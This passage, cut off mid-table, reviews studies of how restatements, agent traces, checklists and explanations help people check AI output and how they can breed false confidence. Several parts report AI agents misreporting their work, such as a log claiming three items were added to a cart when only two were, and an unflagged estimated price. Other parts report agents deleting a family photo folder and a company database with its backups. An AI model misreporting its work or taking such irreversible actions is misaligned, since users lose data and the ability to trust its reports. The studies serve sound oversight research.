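In one invented scenario, an analyst asks for films with a low budget and high gross takings. The resulting chart contains only two points. The explanation shows that the system has read "high" as part of a title and kept only films with that word in their names. The analyst then asks for a budget below 100 million and takings above 100 million. This time the system reverses the second condition and keeps films that took less than 100 million. Rewording the request doesn't fix this, so the analyst changes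 the filter with the controls.

Before building the full system, Feng and colleagues watched nine analysts use a version without explanations. The analysts located the problem in 48 of 80 unexpected results but corrected only 30 by rewording their requests. When the system had failed to recognise the operation they wanted, they located the problem in six of nine cases, but they still didn't know which wording would work and corrected only one.

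Twelve people then used both versions to reproduce a set of charts. They completed 96% of the tasks with the explanations and controls, and 81% without them (p = 0.007), in about the same time. During these tasks and a more open-ended exploration of housing data, they encountered 95 unexpected results with the full system.

| Response to an unexpected result | Times |
|---|---|
| Viewed the explanation and used the controls or hints | 42 |
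| Viewed the explanation only, then revised the request if they saw a problem | 37 |
| Did not use the explanation | 16 |

People preferred the controls for small changes, such as a different number in a filter, and rewrote the request when the repair involved several steps. Some returned to the controls after several failed attempts at rewording. People also used the adjustment features on 45 of the 149 results that were as expected, to explore the data further.

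The system explained itself mainly through a visual display. The version without explanations also lacked the controls and hints, so the higher completion rate can't be credited to the explanations alone. The underlying language software is also far behind current models, which would rarely mistake "high" for part of a title. The preference for a direct control when changing one number is likely to last longer, because the control saves the user from describing the change.

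### Learning how to phrase a request

People might also learn from a restatement how to word their requests, and so have fewer errors to repair later, but the evidence for this is weak. They seem to learn more from examples of effective wording than from explanations of how the system works.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Natural Language Interfaces*, Tolkachev, Zdancewic and colleagues (2022) tested suggested rewordings of commands that had failed. Their system controlled a character in a simple virtual world and accepted only a narrow set of commands. "Go to the blue circle" failed because the system's word for the object was "ball". A program searched the permitted commands that would achieve the user's goal and suggested the one closest in meaning to what the user had typed, which in this case was "Go to the blue ball".

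The researchers collected 50 responses to a series of 17 tasks and measured how often the system could interpret people's own commands in the last ten tasks. It could interpret 50.8% of commands from people who had seen suggestions after earlier attempts, compared with 10.2% from people who had seen none. Two simpler kinds of suggestion worked almost as well, one generated without checking whether the command achieved the goal (49.2%) and the other without using what the user had typed (46.2%). Apparently people benefited mainly from seeing what an acceptable command looked like. The suggestions weren't restatements, because none of them described what the system had done.

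In *Follow the Successful Herd*, Brachman, Pan and colleagues (2023) compared suggestions with explanations of the system's processing. Their 252 participants wrote sentences to create small automated routines, such as saving a file in Dropbox whenever a message arrives in Slack. They had up to five attempts at each of three tasks. Some participants saw no explanation. Some saw which of their words the system had matched to each part of the routine, which is close to a restatement. Others saw a list of alternative matches. Further groups saw suggestions, which were words that previous users had added or removed to improve their results.

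People who saw suggested words and phrases to add repaired their requests more often than people who saw how the system had matched their words (p < 0.01). They also did better than people who saw alternative matches or words to remove. But Brachman and colleagues report no significant advantage over people who saw no explanation. The suggestions were also unrealistically good because they came from people who had attempted the same task, while a real system would have to guess what the user was trying to do.

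None of the explanations significantly improved people's understanding of the system, either. In their own descriptions, 59% of participants recognised that it matched keywords, but only 38% mentioned that it also relied on sentence structure, such as "when this happens, do that". Showing people the matched words may only have reinforced what they already guessed.

Some participants failed because they copied the system's own vocabulary. The diagrams of the routines contained technical labels such as "mailmessage", which people reasonably typed into their requests. The system could produce that label but couldn't interpret it as input, and needed an ordinary word like "email". People could more safely copy wording from the Excel restatements, because the designers had chosen much of it to suit Codex.

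## Checking the work of agents

A restatement of a database query may have five or six steps, and a user can read them all. Agents do much more between the request and the answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs of agents carrying out tasks on websites. On average, the agents took 12 steps and visited five pages, but only about three of those steps contained anything a person would need to check the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

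In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It set the student filter and sorted by price correctly, but it searched in Highland Park, a separate city. The agent's trace, the record of its steps shown to the user, would contain the wrong place name among the clicks. A summary such as "searched student apartments and sorted them by price" (an invented example) would be true but would omit the mistake. Designers therefore have to balance two of the five conditions for a benefit, because people may not read a full list of steps, and a shorter list that is easier to read may leave out the faulty one.

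*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long agent runs, found that in 72% of failed runs, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent did anything about it. These figures don't show how many human readers would notice such a clue, but they suggest that recording more steps is rarely enough by itself.

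### Three studies of one browser agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and can run code and handle files. Its screen shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each of the paper's three studies had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who were somewhat familiar with agents.

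In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once, a setup meant to encourage them to leave the agent working while they did something else. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong final results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
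| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The one failure with the pizza order shows how a trace can mislead even someone who reads it. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two items. The participant could have caught the error by checking the cart, but not by reading the log more carefully.

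In the recipe task, the agent usually went wrong by not scrolling down to the site's appetizer section, an omission that would not appear in a log of its actions. In the aquarium task, its most common error was estimating the youth price after failing to find it. This happened in six runs, and three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three arrived at the correct answer.

These counts measure what the person and the agent achieved together, so they aren't detection rates. They include errors that people saw but could not fix. They also leave out a case in which the agent found only five of six recipes, and the participant knew this but considered the list "probably good enough".

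### Flowchart, summary or checklist

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter ways of presenting a finished run. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A cited summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A checklist set out the requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could still open the full trace. They judged whether each answer was correct or said they had too little information to tell, which the researchers accepted as the right response for some tasks.

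| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The flowchart is the closest of these designs to a restatement of operations, and it did worst on wrong answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical". The steps may well have been logical, since an agent can choose sensible steps and carry one out badly. For example, "Read the reviews of each hike" is a good step even if the agent read the wrong reviews.

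The experiment is too small to establish the ranking, though. Each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so one well-hidden error could have put the flowchart last. The difference between 39% and 65% is only six judgements (9 of 23 compared with 15 of 23). People also spent longest with the checklist and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the summary, so some of the checklist's advantage may have come from the extra checking.

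### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The final study compared two interfaces more carefully, with twelve new participants and tasks balanced between the designs. Each participant judged eight finished runs, half of them wrong. For four runs, they saw the usual trace, with its screenshots and final summary. For the other four, they also saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions, a short account of the path taken, and highlights linking each item to the relevant part of the trace. The study therefore tested the effect of adding a guide to the trace, but because every run came with a trace, it can't show how much the trace itself helped.

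The counts in this table are worked out from the published percentages and average ratings.

| | Trace only | Trace with guide |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
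| Confidence when rightly accepting (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with and without the guide. Accuracy was higher with the guide only because its users accepted two right answers that users of the plain trace rejected.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, the gap is 1.18 points. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the ratings, about 1.34 points, gives 0.88, which a correction for small samples lowers to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

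For overall accuracy, g is 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the data are compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for the rise in confidence (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero. It is based on 11 wrongly accepted answers with each interface and was calculated as if these were independent, although the same person could have supplied more than one. The saving in time is less certain than the article's summary suggests, since its interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero.

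If the change in confidence is real, it matters more than the two extra correct judgements. With the plain trace, people were much more confident when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so doubt was a good reason to check again. With the guide, they were about equally confident in both cases, so they could no longer use their doubt to decide which answers to recheck.

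Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the report was false. This realistically imitates a tool that summarizes an agent's reports, since agents often misreport their work, but an automatic version would add mistakes of its own. A tool that compared each requirement with the web page might show fewer false check marks, but the study didn't test one.

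Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Doing so would narrow any difference between the interfaces, and several of them expected to make less effort in everyday life. Others concentrated on the parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

### What the agent assumed and what it did not find

A restatement normally describes actions, but many of an agent's consequential choices involve no action. To get resident prices for the Seattle Aquarium, people who live in Washington State have to tick a box. Magentic-UI consistently left the box unticked, so it calculated the cost for a family from out of state. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed the family lived in Washington. In the opening study, only two of the twelve participants noticed the assumption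 about the aquarium. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

An accurate log of the aquarium run would have no line about residency, because the agent took no action on it. A list of assumptions could include "the family does not live in Washington State", which the user could confirm or reject at once without knowing how the website works. It could also include "youth price not found; estimated", which would have warned the three people who missed the estimate.

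Participants in the flowchart and checklist study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant would have put the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any". For the final study, the researchers therefore marked unconfirmed requirements with a yellow question mark and contradicted ones with a red cross. This distinction is useful because a contradicted requirement is a reason to reject the answer, while an unconfirmed one is a reason to look further.

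*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for marking gaps this plainly. In the experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the faulty code when it visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects. Many of those who missed a defect had looked for problems, but some ran only generic checks and others found evidence of the defect and misread it. A line such as "youth price not found" would make a silent gap visible, although the experiment did not test such messages.

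Like any other restatement, a list of assumptions shows readers only what its writer thought to include. Two participants in the final study became suspicious when the list was short or empty. Another said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. None of the three studies separated the effect of the assumptions from that of the requirements beside them.

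An agent that makes an assumption without recognizing it is also unlikely to report it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether separate monitoring systems can find consequential choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention, and can point to the evidence for them. These choices include assumptions made when instructions were incomplete and departures from the instructions. The benchmark does not test whether people make better decisions after reading the monitors' findings.

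### Showing the page instead of describing it

HANSEL shortens the trace differently, by using a language model to pick out the pages that the agent relied on. It then reopens them as live web pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place. Each page has a short title describing what the agent did there, and the important details are highlighted in red. In the apartment example, the user sees "Highland Park" in the search box and can change it to Detroit without redoing the student filter or the sorting.

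Zhang and colleagues asked 14 people to check eight answers, four right and four wrong, and to submit the correct answer each time. Participants had HANSEL for half the tasks and, for the other half, an ordinary chat display with links to the pages the agent had visited. Both versions included the step-by-step trace.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers submitted (of 56) | 42 | 46 |
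| Average time for a correct answer | 2 min 48 s | 2 min 10 s |

The time saving was statistically significant. The evidence for a difference in correct answers is much weaker, since a simple comparison of the counts gives p of about 0.36. As in the checklist study, better access to the relevant details made checking faster but not clearly more accurate.

Ordinary source links lose the agent's settings, so a user who follows one may land on a default page and have to rebuild the search before checking anything. Live pages solve this, but only if the right pages are selected. HANSEL missed about one in seven of the relevant pages that human annotators chose. It also deliberately drops abandoned searches, which makes the evidence easier to read, but a user who wants to know whether the agent gave up too early on a better source would have to return to the trace. If the agent answered from memory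 without visiting a supporting page, HANSEL has no page to show, which makes the missing evidence obvious.

### Pausing after each step

The designs above all help people check finished work. Pista, the spreadsheet agent built by Sabouri and colleagues, instead explains its work as it goes. After each step, it describes what it did and why, shows the formula and cells involved, and waits for the user before continuing.

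In an earlier trial with eight people, very small steps were tedious and interrupted the work, while large ones were hard to check. Pista therefore stops when it changes data or a calculation, or when it makes a decision that affects later steps, such as whether to build a pivot table. It groups the minor operations needed for that change into the same step. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user sees the formula once instead of having to inspect 500 highlighted values. This is a sensible rule for restatements in general, because a wrong formula is one mistake to the user, however many cells it affects.

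The 16 participants, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with a simpler version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

| | Summary at the end | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Understanding score | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| Average length of a prompt | 27.6 words | 12.9 words |

Each task had five requirements, so the difference in success was less than a sixth of one requirement. Users detected slightly more problems with Pista, but the tool flagged some of them, so the count doesn't measure the effect of the explanations alone.

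The clearest improvement was in understanding (p = 0.015). After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted how often they mentioned a procedure, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a specific detail. People who had just read an explanation of every formula had more to mention, so the score partly measures how much they remembered. The improvement in understanding didn't lead to noticeably better spreadsheets, but someone who has to defend a budget to a colleague may still value being able to explain it.

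Participants also wrote fewer prompts with Pista. The article gives the average as 3.18 in one place and 2.19 in another, compared with 4.00 for the simpler agent. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, though one figure may leave out edits to individual steps. The prompts were also shorter, because a user correcting one step doesn't need to describe the whole task again. With the simpler agent, many participants hesitated to ask for a correction because they feared it would redo everything and break something that worked.

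The explanations can't be credited with all of this, because Pista also let people pause, edit a step, ask questions, revise a list of requirements before the work began, and branch into an alternative version while keeping the original. The simpler agent had none of these features. Fifteen of the 16 participants used branching, while ten used the explanations and six looked at the underlying formulas. Branching addresses a problem with editable plans, where changing an early step wiped out later corrections. It may have reduced rework as much as any of the text did.

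The article gives no completion times, so we don't know how much time the pausing added. One participant trusted Pista enough to feel less need "to be as thorough" when checking. Checking less thoroughly saves effort but risks missing the agent's errors.

### How often to interrupt

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) directly measured the burden of interruptions in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip. The most common fault was a mismatch between the agent's activity list and the screen. In one case the list read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. People usually looked at the end result first. If it seemed wrong, they read the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that point.

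Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. But checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the task alone. The best number of checks is somewhere in between and depends on when errors occur, as a hypothetical 12-step job shows.

| Where the error occurs | Steps redone if the user checks only at the end | Steps redone if the user checks after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
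|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Step 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Step 11 | 2 | 2 |

If an error is equally likely at any step, the extra checks save four steps of rework on average. Suppose that a step takes the agent 10 seconds and a check takes the user 8. The two extra checks then save an average of 40 seconds when a job contains an error, but add 16 seconds to every job. Ignoring the time spent locating the error, they save time overall only if more than 40% of jobs contain one.

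Zhou and colleagues' model makes the same kind of comparison in more detail. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding an error, correcting it and redoing the affected work. The expected time is based on the probability that the first error is at each step since the last check. The model then works backwards from the end of the job to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

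The researchers tested these schedules with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did six tasks that contained an error and one that didn't. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Most of the benefit came from tasks where the error occurred early.

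| Position of the error | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Users spent 22% less time redoing steps and 17% less time locating errors. Each check was also 38% quicker because users had fewer new steps to consider. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

The saving is this large because the simulated agent often made mistakes. It got 91% of image-editing steps right, so about two-thirds of 12-step jobs would contain an error. Zhou and colleagues based their rates on trial runs with agents, and note that a similar rate would be consistent with benchmarks on which agents completed around 30% of tasks. The best current agents do much better. If an agent got 99% of steps right, only about 11% of 12-step jobs would contain an error, and the extra checks in the invented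 example would take more time than they saved.

Waiting for the agent made up 78% of the total time. A person who checks only at the end can do something else while waiting, but one who makes intermediate checks has to keep coming back. Intermediate checks may therefore take up more of the user's attention even if the task finishes 36 seconds sooner. Zhang and colleagues favor checking at the end for this reason, since people delegate tedious work to avoid having to watch it.

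### During the work or afterwards

The evidence doesn't yet show that people detect more errors when they read a restatement one step at a time. Zhou and colleagues changed only the timing of the checks, but they measured speed and preference and didn't report how many errors people missed. Sabouri and colleagues counted the problems people detected, but they changed much more than the timing. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of several ways of overseeing agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

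There is a stronger case that earlier checks reduce rework. An early mistake can spoil everything built on it, and it becomes harder to trace as the run goes on. In three trials of the cooking game in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study, participants saw that the result was wrong but could not identify the first error. The agent had carried on after its mistake, and participants had expected it to correct itself. Similarly, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the step that a person picks as decisive often comes after the agent first wrote a false belief into its plan or notes. A user who corrects only the later step may see the same error return.

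The timing of a restatement matters most when an action can't be undone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 publicly reported incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. In one, a person asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a computer desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. In another, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Public reports favor dramatic cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common these events are. In both incidents, the users needed a description of the deletion before it happened and a chance to refuse it. An accurate restatement at the end would have told them only what they had lost, and in the second case the deletion was too fast for them to act on even a running commentary.

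Such requests for approval work only if they are rare enough for people to read them. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring one before high-stakes actions whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, and their time-based model could schedule the rest. Users can't be expected to pick out the dangerous moments themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure. Users tended to expect the most serious kinds to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These are expectations, not measured detection rates, but they are a reason to place checks according to the possible harm rather than how suspicious a step looks.

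For actions that can be undone, a short account at the end is often enough if it lists assumptions and gaps and lets the user open the evidence. Mittal and colleagues propose arranging the full record by goals and subgoals instead of by time, so that users can go straight to the part that matters, but they haven't tested this with readers. After an agent changed more code than it should have, one of their participants stopped relying on the agent's summary and now checks the version-control software's list of changed lines before saving any work.

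## When a restatement makes a wrong answer convincing

In the browser-agent study, a guide to the agent's work didn't help people catch more errors, but it seemed to make them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. This fits a general objection to explaining AI output:

1. Fluent detail looks like evidence of careful work.
2. Checking an answer takes effort, and reading an explanation usually takes less.
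3. People therefore accept the explanation instead of checking the answer, even when the answer is wrong.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, illustrates the first two premises. Several participants trusted the charts because they looked clear. One called a chart "very understandable", although that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. The researchers identified only three attempts to verify the data. Five participants said they would trust ChatGPT more if it justified its decisions, which raises the question of whether the extra trust would be deserved.

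### False accounts and true accounts of a mistake

The risk depends on what the restatement describes. Suppose again that someone asks how many Super Bowls New Orleans has won, and the code counts the games the city hosted. The examples below are invented, except for the true account.

| Text beside the wrong number | Example | How a reader could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| False account | Counted rows where Winner is New Orleans Saints | Recount the rows or read the code |
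| True account of a mistaken procedure | Counted rows where Host City is New Orleans | Compare the column with the question |
| Argument for the answer | The table lists every final, so the total is reliable | Check the facts and whether they support the number |

The objection is strongest against a false account, because even a careful reader may find nothing wrong with it. A true account shows the error, so it misleads mainly people who skim it or don't know what the step should have been. Most experiments on overreliance have used arguments, which don't describe the procedure at all.

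People don't always notice which kind of text they are reading. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached the answer, four of them because the responses set out steps. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board that used the wrong board size, and noticed the mistake only after checking sources.

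### Right and wrong answers, with and without explanations

Kim and colleagues then tested explanations and sources on 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions after seeing a response to each from a fictional AI called Theta. The responses were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources, and each participant saw each of the eight combinations once. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right or wrong answer was correct, so each explanation is an argument for its answer.

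The last column is calculated from the other two.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 70% to 79% and with wrong answers from 73% to 80%. Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer but hardly better at telling whether it was right, since the sensitivity measure d′ was close to zero both with and without them.

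Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so participants found the arguments for wrong answers just as good. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, only 28% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 65% when the answer was given alone.

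Explanations did not lower overall accuracy, though, because people gained more from accepting right answers than they lost from accepting wrong ones.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of this gap. A visible contradiction gives readers evidence against the answer, as a true account of a faulty step would, but most people still accepted the answer.

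### When an explanation replaces a slower check

Fact-checking provides clearer evidence that people may read an explanation instead of checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged 20 claims designed to be hard to verify, and different groups saw different kinds of help. ChatGPT's explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims, which is weak evidence of how accurate current models are.

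| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim false and then confirmed its details, saying that Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York.

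People can also miss errors when the evidence is in front of them. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged AI answers to questions about short passages. They accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of "Khagan". The highlighting meant to explain this answer included the words "posthumously declared" from the passage. Those words referred to the founding of the dynasty, so the highlighting could make the wrong answer look well supported.

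Participants who trusted the AI more judged fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38), and so did those who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). These correlations cover all the answers, half of which were wrong, so anyone inclined to accept them was bound to do badly. They also don't show that helpful explanations caused the mistakes, because people who miss an error have little reason to rate the explanation as unhelpful. Performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation, or between having an explanation and having none. People judged 81 of 120 answers correctly with ChatGPT's explanations and 87 of 120 without any. The safest conclusion is that designers shouldn't use helpfulness ratings as evidence that people can detect errors.

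### Accurate details that support a wrong conclusion

Doctors face a similar problem when an AI describes an X-ray accurately but draws the wrong conclusion. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading X-rays, but were not specialist radiologists, each examined 80 chest X-rays. An AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a map highlighting the areas that influenced the AI, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both.

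Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. Their ratings measure whether the explanation accurately described the patient's X-ray, not whether it matched what the model did.

Across all images, participants were similarly accurate with all four versions. But when the AI was wrong, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. The text was most harmful when its facts were relatively accurate. In those cases, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than with no explanation.

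They still preferred the written explanations and rated them highest on all five qualities the researchers asked about. They also thought the AI that used maps was 17% less accurate than the one that used text, although both were equally accurate. Participants took 43 seconds per image with text and 36 seconds without an explanation, so they probably didn't just ignore the text.

A true restatement could mislead in a similar way. A reader might confirm that the table has a "Host City" column and that the code counted its entries correctly, but never ask whether it was the right column to count. But the restatement has one advantage over the X-ray text, because it contains the mistaken choice.

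False details can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 69 people who identified birds from photographs. Participants made their own choice, saw an AI's suggestion and a sentence describing the bird, and could then change their answer. The AI's suggestion was wrong half the time, and the description was wrong for half of the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones.

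The 28 non-experts identified 48.8% of the birds correctly when the description matched the species the AI suggested and 42.9% when it didn't. The lower score seems to have come mainly from people ignoring correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, an inaccurate description didn't significantly affect whether people kept their own correct answer. Experts resisted wrong suggestions better than non-experts did. Wording such as "definitely" or "might be" also had no significant effect, so a confident tone alone may matter less than the objection implies.

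### Explanations with no basis in the model

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, came closest to testing a false restatement. Their 80 participants guessed whether each of ten songs had come first or last in a past Eurovision Song Contest. They read the lyrics, listened to a 20-second clip and made a choice, then saw what they believed were an AI's predictions and could change their minds. A program actually generated the predictions from the participants' own choices, contradicting some of them so that exactly half the predictions were right.

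One group of 40 saw only the predictions. The other group also saw explanations that attributed each prediction to a line of the lyrics. The researchers had picked each line at random and asked ChatGPT to write a convincing explanation of how it influenced the prediction.

| | No explanation | Invented explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them | 8% | 8% |
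| Changed from a right answer to a wrong one | 9% | 7% |
| People who changed at least one answer | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Median trust score (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | −0.22 |

The first two rows show how often participants switched when they had the chance, averaged across participants. The invented explanations did not make people more likely to follow the AI. People who saw them reported slightly higher trust, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and none of the differences between groups in switching or trust was statistically significant.

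This is weak evidence that false accounts are harmless. People changed their answers so rarely that the study had little chance of detecting an effect. The group with explanations had also done better and taken longer before seeing any predictions. Readers didn't recognize that the explanations were false, either. Of the 23 who commented on them, 16 found them at least somewhat plausible, though some of those doubted that the AI had enough information. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, and nobody pointed out that the AI couldn't have judged it from lyrics and names alone.

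### Reasoning text from newer models

Many current models write reasoning text before answering. Like a restatement, this text presents steps, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study in which 125 people judged solutions to problems from an engineering entrance exam. Half of the solutions were wrong. The participants had finished high school and knew some of the relevant science, but the researchers chose problems that most of them could not solve.

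The middle two columns show the share of answers people accepted. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies.

| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
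| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative, but their figures only partly support this. With the full reasoning, people accepted many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones. "False trust", which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation (47%). Each acceptance figure comes from at most 100 judgements, so a difference of five points could easily be chance.

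Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, came closer to testing a visible mistake in a procedure. They planted one error, such as a faulty calculation or a false premise, in some worked solutions written by GPT-5. Fifty people saw solutions in six formats. They preferred those that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they found and located errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct solutions, and people trusted these formats highly and were less willing to verify them. A layout that looks organized may therefore worsen the problem the objection describes.

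### Is a restatement cheaper to check?

A defender of restatements can accept most of these results and reply that they concern arguments for an answer, not descriptions of how the system got it. An argument that Brazil has most of South America's population doesn't make it much easier to check whether that is true. A grounded restatement briefly describes the procedure, which the reader can compare with the question.

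*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats overreliance as partly a choice that weighs effort against benefit. When the researchers made a task harder, people used the explanations more, and they relied on wrong answers less than people who saw only the AI's prediction did. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Overreliance fell when people could earn a larger bonus for doing well. Participants also gave up money for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. Fok and Weld's maze example supports the same view.

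The Super Bowl example passes this test if the restatement is true. Noticing that the method uses the wrong column, "Host City", is easier than checking the number by finding and counting the Saints' wins among several dozen games. The crowd workers who chose among seven descriptions of table queries took about 7 to 11 seconds per description, though this isn't a direct comparison with checking the answers by hand.

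A simple formula shows why this difference matters. A check saves time on average if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the time lost by accepting a wrong answer, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose L is ten minutes.

| Invented example | Time | Errors revealed | Worth doing if the error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
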